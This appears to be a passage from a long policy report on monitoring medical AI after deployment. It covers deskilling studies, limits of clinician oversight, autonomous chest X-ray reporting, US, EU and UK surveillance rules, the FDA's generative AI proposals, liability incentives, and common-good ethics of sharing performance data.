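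The study's weakness is its before-and-after design. Sánchez points out that differences in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the fall, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patient selection seems a particular risk, because the study counted only patients examined without the software, and once a centre has it, doctors may use it more for some kinds of patient than others.

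In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

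| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. But this is not a direct replication of the Polish study, because the Polish doctors still had AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. In the inexperienced group, about 17 more months of practice could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven doctors in that group also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

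Two other studies are evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after the software was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The Polish result is therefore not strong evidence that AI generally erodes skill. It is still a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, because even a temporary loss would matter when the software fails.

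### Price's case against relying on clinicians

A "human in the loop" is a person who reviews each AI output before it takes effect. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals ask too much of this person. In his account, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, national bodies test and approve tools but expect clinicians to judge each recommendation for themselves. Hospitals are supposed to test the tools locally, but those without the staff to do so leave that to clinicians too. Clinicians are then the last people who can catch errors that the regulator and the hospital have missed.

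Price thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to catch the AI's mistakes. The hospitals with the least money for testing rely most on clinicians to do this, but their clinicians also tend to be the most rushed. Clinicians may also lack the information they need to correct for bias. Makers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

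In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited role, supported by training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants developers to test AI as a tool that can work safely with little expert supervision. Experts would then check random samples of its output. He adds that such tools could bring specialist knowledge to places without specialists.

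The experiments support Price's view that clinicians are an unreliable check, and some failures can't be detected by any individual reviewer. A doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time can't tell that a tool misses two-thirds of sepsis cases. But an imperfect check can still be worth keeping. The NHS readers found 39% of the cancers that their AI had missed, and screening would have missed these if the AI had worked alone. Price's long-term plan also needs much better evidence than most makers now produce, since few devices have gone through a prospective trial.

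### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some companies already sell AI that reports normal images by itself. Oxipit received the first European certificate for software that does this with chest X-rays. In September 2026, Vara received one for normal breast-screening examinations, valid in 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

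*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the UK should let AI report normal chest X-rays without a human signing off. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. But UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is illegal. Patients may also object. In a survey the paper cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

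Developers can set the threshold so that the software rarely calls an abnormal X-ray normal. With such thresholds, sensitivity was above 99% in the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays show an abnormality, sensitivity is 99% and specificity is 50%. The software would correctly report 3,000 X-rays as normal and miss 40 abnormal ones. Radiologists would have 30% fewer X-rays to read, and 1.3% of the software's "normal" reports would be wrong.

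Without the software, radiologists would also miss some of those 40 abnormalities. If they performed as the NHS readers did on mammograms, they would find about 28 when reading alone, but only 16 when shown the AI's result. These figures are rough because reading chest X-rays is a different task, but they suggest that removing a radiologist who has already seen the AI's result would lead to fewer additional missed abnormalities than one might expect.

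Radiologists also use information that isn't in the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. What counts as normal also depends on the patient, since harmless old lung changes that are unremarkable in an elderly person would be surprising in a young one.

If radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the AI labels normal, the hospital also loses a way to monitor the software, because it can no longer compare their reports with the AI's for those X-rays and investigate disagreements. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would be an adequate substitute. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays.

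How soon the hospital would notice a problem depends on the share of "normal" X-rays that radiologists reread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1.3% to 2.6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need to reread about 600. If they reread one in 20, which preserves 95% of the time saved, the hospital would have to take about 40,000 chest X-rays to reach that number, which would take more than a year at 100 a day. Rereading every "normal" X-ray for the first few weeks and then reducing the share would show sooner if a tool doesn't suit the hospital.

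Radiologists should not know which X-rays are in the sample, since the AI's verdict could influence them. The hospital could mix these X-rays unmarked into the ordinary worklist. Nash and colleagues also worry that radiologists who see only suspicious X-rays may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. Mixing in the sample would address this too.

Rereading a sample can't protect patients outside it, and it won't reveal abnormalities that radiologists also overlook. To find those, the hospital would have to check whether patients with "normal" reports were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

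## What must makers, hospitals and regulators do after approval?

Once a diagnostic tool is on sale in the US, its maker has to report certain injuries and malfunctions, but usually nobody has to check whether the tool is still accurate. European and British laws require more of makers, and increasingly of hospitals.

| Duty after a tool goes on sale | US | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker collects performance data | Complaints always, wider data only if the FDA requires it | Yes | Yes |
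| Maker reports a death | Within 30 days | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Hospital reports a death | Yes | Depends on national law | Encouraged |
| Hospital monitors the tool | No general duty | Yes, once the AI Act's rules for devices apply | Yes, in England and Wales |

### Software outside the US device rules

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't normally regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). In 2016, Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's written record may qualify, but an AI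 image reader can't.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. According to Mondaq, it still matters whether a clinician can independently evaluate the output. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software just because it gives a single recommendation. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) objects that busy doctors may not open an explanation when the answer looks reasonable. The experiments with planted errors support this objection, since doctors who were free to check the advice often followed it anyway.

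The AHA, which represents American hospitals, points out that the law requires the FDA to report on the risks and benefits of exempt software. Since makers don't have to report incidents with this software, the agency will have little data on the risks unless people volunteer it.

The general-purpose chatbots that clinicians already use probably meet the legal definition of a medical device yet remain largely unregulated, according to a medical journal article summarised in Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025). If so, the gap exists partly because current law is not being enforced. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which fall under the federal office for health information technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

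State laws fill some of the gap. Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when they use generative AI to write to them about their health, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has reviewed the message, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how often the messages are wrong. Golshani, who reads scans and develops clinical software, writes in *How California should watch medical AI* that a newer California AI law covers some software of this kind.

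### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker make some changes without a new review. In the plan, the maker describes each change, how it will develop and test the new version, and what could go wrong.

Suppose a company expects hospitals to buy a new type of mammography machine. It could propose to retrain its software on images from that machine, test it on 2,000 stored examinations, and release it only if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity doesn't fall. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company doesn't need to ask again before releasing a version that passes.

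The FDA accepted the first such plans around 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Cassidy's bill would go further by letting the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

These plans cover changes the maker intends to make. They don't help when the tool stays the same but something at the hospital changes, as with the mammography machine update described earlier. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies the same problem in the FDA's quality rules, under which a design change triggers new checks but a gradual decline in performance may not.

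When a product is built on another company's language model, that company can change the model without the device maker's involvement. The device maker can negotiate for notice of updates or for the right to stay on a fixed version. It can also rerun the same test cases every night. A consultant at Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get FDA clearance, proposed this to the agency in 2024 (Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). Because the test cases stay the same, they would reveal a change in the model but not in the patients.

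### The ECRI contract

American makers and hospitals must report some injuries, but those reports miss most wrong diagnoses. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order a maker to collect data on a device already on sale. But according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, the agency has said this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

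The contract ECRI announced in December 2026 is an attempt to get better data without new legal duties. ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyse 12 months of performance data from the AI devices they use, and publish the results in a web-based monitoring tool. Hospitals can also use the tool to document how their own devices perform. ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory as well. Recruitment of hospitals runs through March 2027. If the 12 months start only after recruitment ends, a full year of data won't exist until spring 2028.

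Hospitals that volunteer are likely to be better than average at looking after their AI, so the results may be too favourable. The data will also be less useful if hospitals supply only counts of alerts and malfunctions rather than confirmed diagnoses, because those counts are a poor measure of missed disease. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November that ECRI had separately extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and had begun to receive reports (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)).

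### Testing generative AI like a doctor

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence are giving information, directing the user to do something, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the agency's examples, which Innolitics describes, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk, although both only give information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep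 infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

A maker can't lower a product's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA would also count a chatbot as failing if it sent everyone to the emergency department. But the agency hasn't decided how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing classes of medical device.

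A language model can receive an unlimited variety of questions, so nobody can test them all. The FDA's answer is to borrow from how medicine assesses doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The process has two stages before sale:

1. In benchmarking, the maker tests the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on standard cases. The FDA lists ten areas to choose from, including recognising emergencies, asking for missing information, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
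2. In clinical confirmation, the maker shows that the product works in realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, it might use past patient records, silent mode, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective trial.

After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of real conversations, much as doctors face periodic reassessment.

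The comparison with doctors is imperfect because language models are less consistent, as Wu and colleagues found when they changed irrelevant details. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because a doctor who handles one case of chest pain well will probably handle a similar one well. The FDA includes tests with reworded questions and long conversations, which should catch some of the models' inconsistency. Actors playing patients are also a better test than written cases, because people often fail to get the right answer from a model that can produce it.

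For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a "reference clinician". Digital Health Insights notes that the agency hasn't settled whether this should be a generalist or a specialist, and that the comparison may fit poorly with liability law. The comparison also requires many cases when severe errors are rare. If clinicians and the device both make severe errors in 2% of cases, the maker would need about 1,600 reviewed cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 3% or more for the device, at the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing a worse one.

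### Less testing before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about versions is correct.

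The trade protects patients only if monitoring finds errors quickly. Suppose 100 hospitals each see 50 confirmed cases of a disease a year, and a new tool misses 20% of them instead of the expected 10%. By the earlier calculation, detecting this reliably takes about 69 confirmed cases. If the hospitals pool their results, they reach that number in five days, after about seven extra missed cases. If each hospital relies on its own results, it needs nearly 17 months, and by then the tool has missed about 690 extra cases across the 100 hospitals. Both times are longer if diagnoses take months to confirm.

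No system in the US pools results like this yet, and the FDA may not be able to require one. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, and Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach almost certainly would. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because monitoring after sale has limits (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). That reasoning applies at least as strongly to generative AI, whose errors are harder to count. The agency would need a working monitoring system before it could safely relax its review.

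### Who should do the monitoring?

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it.

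In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber fears that if a small difference in wording moves a product into a much stricter category, makers will design products to avoid that category rather than to reduce risk. It also wants products tested on the specific tasks they will perform, not on general "competency". The FDA already intends to choose tests according to a product's intended use, so it and the Chamber may disagree less than it seems.

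An earlier FDA request for comments on monitoring all AI devices drew more than 100 responses, which were similarly split, MedTech Dive reported. The AHA wanted makers to be required to monitor their devices, through anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance depending on the risk, and warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to do the monitoring. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible for it. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that existing quality rules are robust and that extra requirements could harm safety and innovation.

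Patients asked for things that neither side emphasised. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to count the extra appointments, delays and distress that follow a device's mistake. A count of false positives would miss some of these harms. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted makers and hospitals to tell patients when AI affects their care and when a model changes.

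Makers and hospitals need to monitor AI tools together. The maker knows the model and sees results from many customers, but it usually can't see which patients turned out to be ill. The hospital has the diagnoses and often sets the alert threshold, but it can't inspect or repair the model. The maker could reasonably be responsible for analysing performance and fixing faults, and the hospital for supplying patient outcomes and reporting changes to its equipment, though small hospitals would need help with their share.

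### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to do much of this work. A maker must actively collect and analyse data on a device's performance for as long as the device is in use. For most diagnostic software, it must also write a safety report every year or every two years, depending on the risk class. It must report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health within ten days, and other serious incidents within 15 days.

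Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This addresses a weakness of single-case reports, which can't show that a tool's probabilities are wrong. But makers still have to learn of the incidents, and the regulation only requires governments to encourage clinicians and patients to report them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals. Most AI devices that need an independent assessment before sale count as "high-risk" under the act. Hospitals that use them must monitor them according to the maker's instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee the devices. If a hospital has reason to think that a device presents a risk, it must stop using the device and inform the maker and the authorities.

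As adopted in 2024, the act would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. It is therefore risky to plan around the dates and duties in the 2024 text, but the Medical Device Regulation's monitoring duties already apply.

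In Britain, the maker of a tool is legally responsible for surveillance, and the NHS organisation that adopts it is responsible for helping. Under the MHRA guidance *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, the adopter should monitor continuously for drift, assess the effect of each update, and report concerns to the maker and to the regulator's Yellow Card system. In England and Wales, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 legally requires monitoring of changes. The MHRA guidance doesn't specify how many cases to check or how large a decline should stop a tool's use, so two hospitals could both comply but have very different chances of noticing a fault.

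The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Its questions include how to keep patients safe as AI changes and how to divide responsibility among companies, health services and clinicians.

### Should surveillance cover every tool?

The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank that favours market-based health policy, argues for monitoring only some AI devices, mainly those that can give different outputs for identical inputs and could also cause significant harm. Makers of tools that adapt to new data would repeat their pre-sale tests, less and less often if the results stayed stable. For tools whose design makes their output vary, such as language models, hospitals would collect data on errors and pool summaries in a shared registry.

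The case for targeted monitoring is strong. Suppose a hospital has 20 AI tools and fully monitoring each one takes 100 hours a year, the invented figure used earlier. Monitoring them all would take 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, and a small hospital could give up useful tools as a result. Golshani describes outpatient scans that sat in the queue before anyone noticed appendicitis, a hip fracture or bleeding in the brain. Software that reorders the queue might have found these sooner.

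But Paragon chooses the wrong targets, because drift can make even a locked model less accurate. Paragon cites version 1 of the Epic sepsis model as a notorious failure, but that model's problem was not that it gave different scores for identical data. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association makes a similar mistake when it suggests that locked models may not need monitoring after sale.

Repeating the maker's original tests has the same limitation. A locked model will pass them every time, however much a hospital's patients have changed. Paragon also allows for tests with hospitals' own data, which would be much more informative. Its shared registry is a good idea too, because comparing hospitals can reveal a local problem that the maker's tests would miss.

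It would be better to target monitoring by the harm a missed diagnosis would do, and to keep some brief checks for every tool. In the example, the hospital could fully monitor the five tools for conditions such as stroke, sepsis and cancer, and spend ten hours a year on each of the others to confirm that they are running and flagging about as many patients as before. That would take 650 hours, a third of the time. The brief checks would miss many falls in sensitivity, but those falls would do less harm because full monitoring would cover the tools for the most dangerous conditions.

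### How liability affects the search for errors

A company that has to compensate patients for its tool's mistakes has a reason to find those mistakes early. Paragon thinks this incentive will persuade makers to join voluntary surveillance. It expects makers of complex AI to lose a common defence, the learned intermediary rule, under which a company that properly warned the doctor may not be liable for the doctor's decision. Courts may not agree, and the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) describes the law as still evolving.

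Liability gives makers a weaker reason to look for missed diagnoses than for obvious failures. Suppose monitoring costs a maker $50,000 a year and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $2 million of harm. On average, it prevents $200,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. But if patients can trace only one in ten of these injuries to the software, the maker expects to save $20,000 in compensation, less than the monitoring costs. Monitoring may also increase its legal costs, because the records could help patients sue. A legal duty to monitor changes this calculation because makers can be penalized for not monitoring.

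The EU has tried to make such cases easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. Makers will therefore gain less from keeping no records or withholding them.

American doctors fear being blamed whatever they do. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position, in which doctors answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The AMA will also seek laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or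 to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

The second part of the policy could reduce automation bias, because a doctor who suspects the AI is wrong would have less to fear from overruling it. It could also protect doctors who ignore correct alerts without thinking, unless the law still requires them to have a medical reason for doing so. The first part gives makers a stronger incentive to fix faults, but it wouldn't cover a hospital that copied another's alert threshold and missed half its sepsis cases. The AMA's own framework for AI agents, which Kallur describes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, handles this better because it assigns accountability according to who had control, knew the risks and could have prevented the harm.

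Under that principle, a hospital that finds a tool's performance has declined but keeps using it is in a worse legal position than one that never checked. Legal protection for error reports that hospitals share with patient safety organisations reduces this disincentive to check, but it doesn't cover patients' original medical records.

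## What does the common good ask of medical AI?

People call safety information about medical AI a common good in two senses. Economists, who usually say "public good", mean that many hospitals can use the same information, so no single hospital has enough reason to pay for it. Philosophers and theologians mean the shared conditions that people need to live well, including healthcare they can trust. The economic idea explains why hospitals learn too little about their tools, but deciding who should pay to change that, and what hospitals may ask of patients, requires a moral argument.

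### Ten hospitals and one audit

Suppose ten hospitals use the same sepsis tool, which has a fault that none of them has noticed. An audit that would find the fault costs $90,000. That is a realistic price: Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a 2017 estimate of the same amount for validating a kidney tool at one site and fitting it into the work there. Fixing the fault would save each hospital $30,000, or $300,000 in total. Hospital A can compare four outcomes:

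| Who pays for the audit | Cost to A | Saving to A | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A alone | $90,000 | $30,000 | −$60,000 |
| All ten hospitals | $9,000 | $30,000 | +$21,000 |
| The other nine | $0 | $30,000 | +$30,000 |

Hospital A does best if the other hospitals pay for the audit, and the same is true of each of them. If they all wait, nobody runs it. The $30,000 figure leaves out most of what patients lose when a tool misses sepsis, so the real loss is larger.

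Even a hospital that runs the audit may keep the result to itself. Suppose A treats so much sepsis that fixing the fault is worth $100,000 to it, so it pays for the audit alone. Publishing the result would take staff time, and a patient's lawyer might use it in court. If A expects this to cost $15,000, it does better to fix its own system and say nothing, and the other nine hospitals lose $270,000. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, suggest that policymakers consider safe harbours, legal protections for those who share such information. A safe harbour should cover the report but not the continued use of a tool that the hospital knows is faulty.

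The example assumes that A's findings are equally useful everywhere. A faulty software update might affect all ten hospitals, but the others would learn little about their own alert thresholds from a badly chosen one at A. The audit is still worth its price to the group if each of the other nine hospitals gets at least 22% of A's benefit ($30,000 + 9 × $6,700 ≈ $90,000). Below that, separate local checks are a better use of the money.

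Real hospitals face similar incentives. Price notes that only 0.7% of the FDA's device reports come from people and organisations with no duty to report, and that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, by Angus, Khera and colleagues, reports that insurers pay nothing for the use of most AI tools and don't cover the full cost of the rest. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that researchers worry some hospitals may skip thorough evaluation because of its cost.

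Giving results only to those who contribute can discourage free-riding. For example, only Epic customers who share their data can use Cosmos, which uses pooled patient records to predict how similar patients will fare. Price objects that one company then gets most of the benefit. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools. The College uses these results to show each hospital how its own tools are performing and to look for trends across hospitals. Joyce and colleagues consider the registry an early model for wider sharing. Hospitals are also more likely to share results when collection is automatic, because sharing then takes little work.

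### What Leo XIV says

In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, written to a congress on AI and medicine in Rome, Pope Leo XIV (2025) welcomed the benefits of technology in medicine and asked individuals and public bodies to give priority to human dignity and the common good. He wrote that care can't be reduced to solving a problem, so AI must strengthen the relationship between patients and those who care for them. By this standard, an accurate tool could still be a bad one if it left doctors with less time to talk to patients. He also called for broad collaboration across borders, because the economic interests at stake lead to a struggle for control.

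Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, followed in May 2026. In Catholic Health World's *Pope Leo XIV’s recent encyclical illuminates how and why AI decision-makers must* (2026), Catholic health leaders say that the encyclical mentions healthcare only briefly, so hospitals mostly have to work out for themselves how its principles apply. One of them, the ethicist Becket Gremmels, draws on its passages on war to argue that in medicine too, only humans should make life-and-death decisions, and that it must be possible to trace who was responsible.

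Leo XIV, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, defines the common good as the social conditions that let people, individually and in groups, reach fulfilment more fully and easily. He adds that it is not the sum of individual benefits. Suppose a new tool raises the detection of a disease from 85% to 92% among 900 ill patients in a majority group, but lowers it from 85% to 72% among 100 in a poorer minority. It finds 63 more patients in the majority and 13 fewer in the minority, a net gain of 50. Someone who only adds up benefits would use it for everyone. Leo XIV wants justice to start with the worst off, so a hospital that followed him would need to protect the minority, such as by keeping the old method for them. The encyclical gives no formula for deciding what to do if the hospital couldn't separate the groups.

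Leo XIV counts algorithms and data among the goods intended for everyone, and holds that the right to private property is subordinate to that purpose. He calls for independent checks and fair access to data. He says someone identifiable must answer for an AI system's decisions, monitor them and put right any harm. He also defends subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should support local institutions instead of taking over their role. In hospitals, this principle would favour a national registry that helps a small hospital check its own tools over a central body that decides everything for it.

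### Secular arguments for the common good

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches some similar conclusions without religious premises. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (London, 2022) begins with the duty to care for patients. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so a well-meaning doctor can give a treatment that is useless or harmful. The duty to care therefore requires a duty to learn what works.

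London thinks the structure of health systems makes it harder for medical AI to serve the common good. Developers, researchers and hospitals each follow their own incentives, and the combined result may not serve patients. Researchers may choose questions because the data already exist, and many teams build models for the same task without testing them properly. In one registry, 58% of the cardiovascular prediction models had never been externally validated. In a review of 65 randomised trials, two-fifths of the prediction tools that had done well in earlier studies brought patients no benefit over routine care.

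This goes further than the economic argument. In the ten-hospital example, money would solve the problem, but London points out that more data has limited value if it reflects billing needs or past injustice. He cites an estimate that adjusting a kidney test for race left 3.3 million Black Americans under-treated. Pooling records from many hospitals that made this adjustment would repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

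Public health ethics deals with measures that affect whole populations, where asking each person for consent may be impractical. Luenprakansit and Schulman, in *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, apply it to AI that watches hospital rooms through cameras and other sensors. They use six questions from the ethicist Nancy Kass:

1. What are the programme's public health goals?
2. How well does it achieve them?
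3. What are its burdens?
4. Can it reduce those burdens, or are there alternatives?
5. Does it operate fairly?
6. How can it balance benefits and burdens fairly?

Greater burdens need stronger justification. These questions also apply to a registry of AI performance, and the second may be the hardest to answer. A registry without confirmed diagnoses would do badly on that question, so the case for using patients' data would be weak. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) also treats the subject as a public health issue, and criticises current governance for concentrating on development, local validation and one-time compliance.

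The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) calls for developers, hospitals and governments to share responsibility. It aims for a learning health system, which routinely uses records of past care to improve future care, and says that misaligned incentives and fragmentation have helped prevent such a system in the US. But a code of conduct can't remove those incentives. In the example above, a hospital that adopted the code and paid for the whole audit itself would still lose $60,000.

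### Should hospitals have to share good results too?

Price argues that hospitals should share good results as well as bad ones. Most proposals for monitoring AI concentrate on errors, but a hospital can also learn from another's success. A tool may work unusually well for one group of patients, or a hospital may find a better way to act on its alerts. Suppose one of the ten hospitals sends its sepsis alerts to a dedicated nurse, and patients get antibiotics an hour sooner. A system that collects only failures would not record this. Price thinks the infrastructure for reporting bad results could also handle many good ones at little extra cost, although someone would still have to write up a change in how staff work.

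Collecting both good and bad results also gives a less biased picture of how well a tool works. If three hospitals report that a tool has got worse and seven report nothing, nobody can tell whether it still works at those seven or whether they never checked. Voluntary sharing of good results would bias the record the other way, because hospitals would publish the ones that made them look good.

Price doubts that requiring hospitals to share improvements in their use of AI would discourage them from finding any, even though competitors could copy them for free. Hospitals mostly make these improvements to solve their own problems, and doing so is cheap compared with developing a drug or a device. He suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, could pay for AI on condition that hospitals report how it performs and how they use it. Medicare already ties some payments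 to the share of patients who return to hospital within 30 days.

Payment would also give hospitals a reason to make their figures look good. For example, a hospital could choose the definition of sepsis that gives its tool the highest AUROC. Any obligation would therefore need standard definitions, and paying hospitals for complete reports would be safer than paying them for good results.

Companies may object that performance data are trade secrets. Price replies that it is "deeply unhelpful" to treat such information as property. The US Constitution restricts the government from taking private property, which can include trade secrets, without compensation, but he thinks a rule that applied only to future data, as a condition of funding or approval, would avoid most of this problem. A rival might be able to rebuild a model from its parameters or training data, but not from the fact that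 it caught 82% of sepsis cases at one hospital. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to protect the parameters but a poor reason to withhold performance results. American policy may be moving away from disclosure. In December 2025, the government proposed withdrawing some of the rules that require makers of health record software to disclose how their AI was trained and how it performs.

### Do patients have a duty to share their records?

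London places the duty to learn on clinicians and health systems. One could extend it to patients by arguing that everyone who gets good treatment benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients. By this argument, someone who accepts the benefit but keeps their own record out of research is free-riding, like a hospital that waits for others to pay for an audit. But patients are in a weaker position than hospitals. They are often ill when they have to decide, may have no choice of hospital, and gave the information to get treatment. They also bear the risk if their records leak.

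Leo XIV seems to support both sharing data and limiting its use. He wants data managed as a shared good because many people contribute to it, but he also calls health data the new "rare earths" of power, which others extract from poor regions, often under the pretext of aid or research. People should be able to decide who uses data about them, how, and for whose benefit. He doesn't explain what should happen when a patient refuses a use that would help others. *From AI Efficiency to Human Dignity*, a commentary on the encyclical, asks whether patients can understand, contest or refuse secondary uses of their data, and whether researchers treat poor populations as partners or mainly as a source of data.

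Monitoring creates less conflict between privacy and the common good than most research does. To check a tool, a hospital compares its output with diagnoses in the hospital's own records, so nobody outside sees them. It can then send a registry four numbers: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Small counts can still identify someone, such as the only child in a town with a rare disease, so the hospital should combine or withhold those. This is close to an ordinary safety check, and it seems reasonable to do it without asking each patient. But patients should at least be able to refuse if a hospital wants to give their full records to a company to build a new product.

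Refusals also make monitoring less effective, which may harm the patients who refuse. If half the patients in a minority group opt out, a hospital needs about twice as long to collect enough cases to notice that a tool is failing that group. Past mistreatment may justify their distrust, so forcing them to participate could make it worse. Showing them what earlier checks found, and what the hospital changed as a result, would give them a better reason to take part.

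Hospitals or governments could use the common good to justify harming a few patients for the sake of many. Public health ethics is more open to this reasoning than Catholic teaching is. Luenprakansit and Schulman describe public health surveillance as utilitarian, because its supporters judge that the benefit to the population exceeds the burden on individuals. The two also describe a project that put cameras in eight intensive care rooms to collect data for AI. The researchers told patients about it in a privacy notice and masked faces, but the masking sometimes failed. For Leo XIV, by contrast, a person is always an end and never just a means, so the common good can't require the sacrifice of an individual. Researchers respect this limit when they count a tool's past mistakes, but they would violate it if they withheld antibiotics at random from patients with probable sepsis to measure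 the tool's accuracy better.

### Who pays in small, rural and low-income settings?

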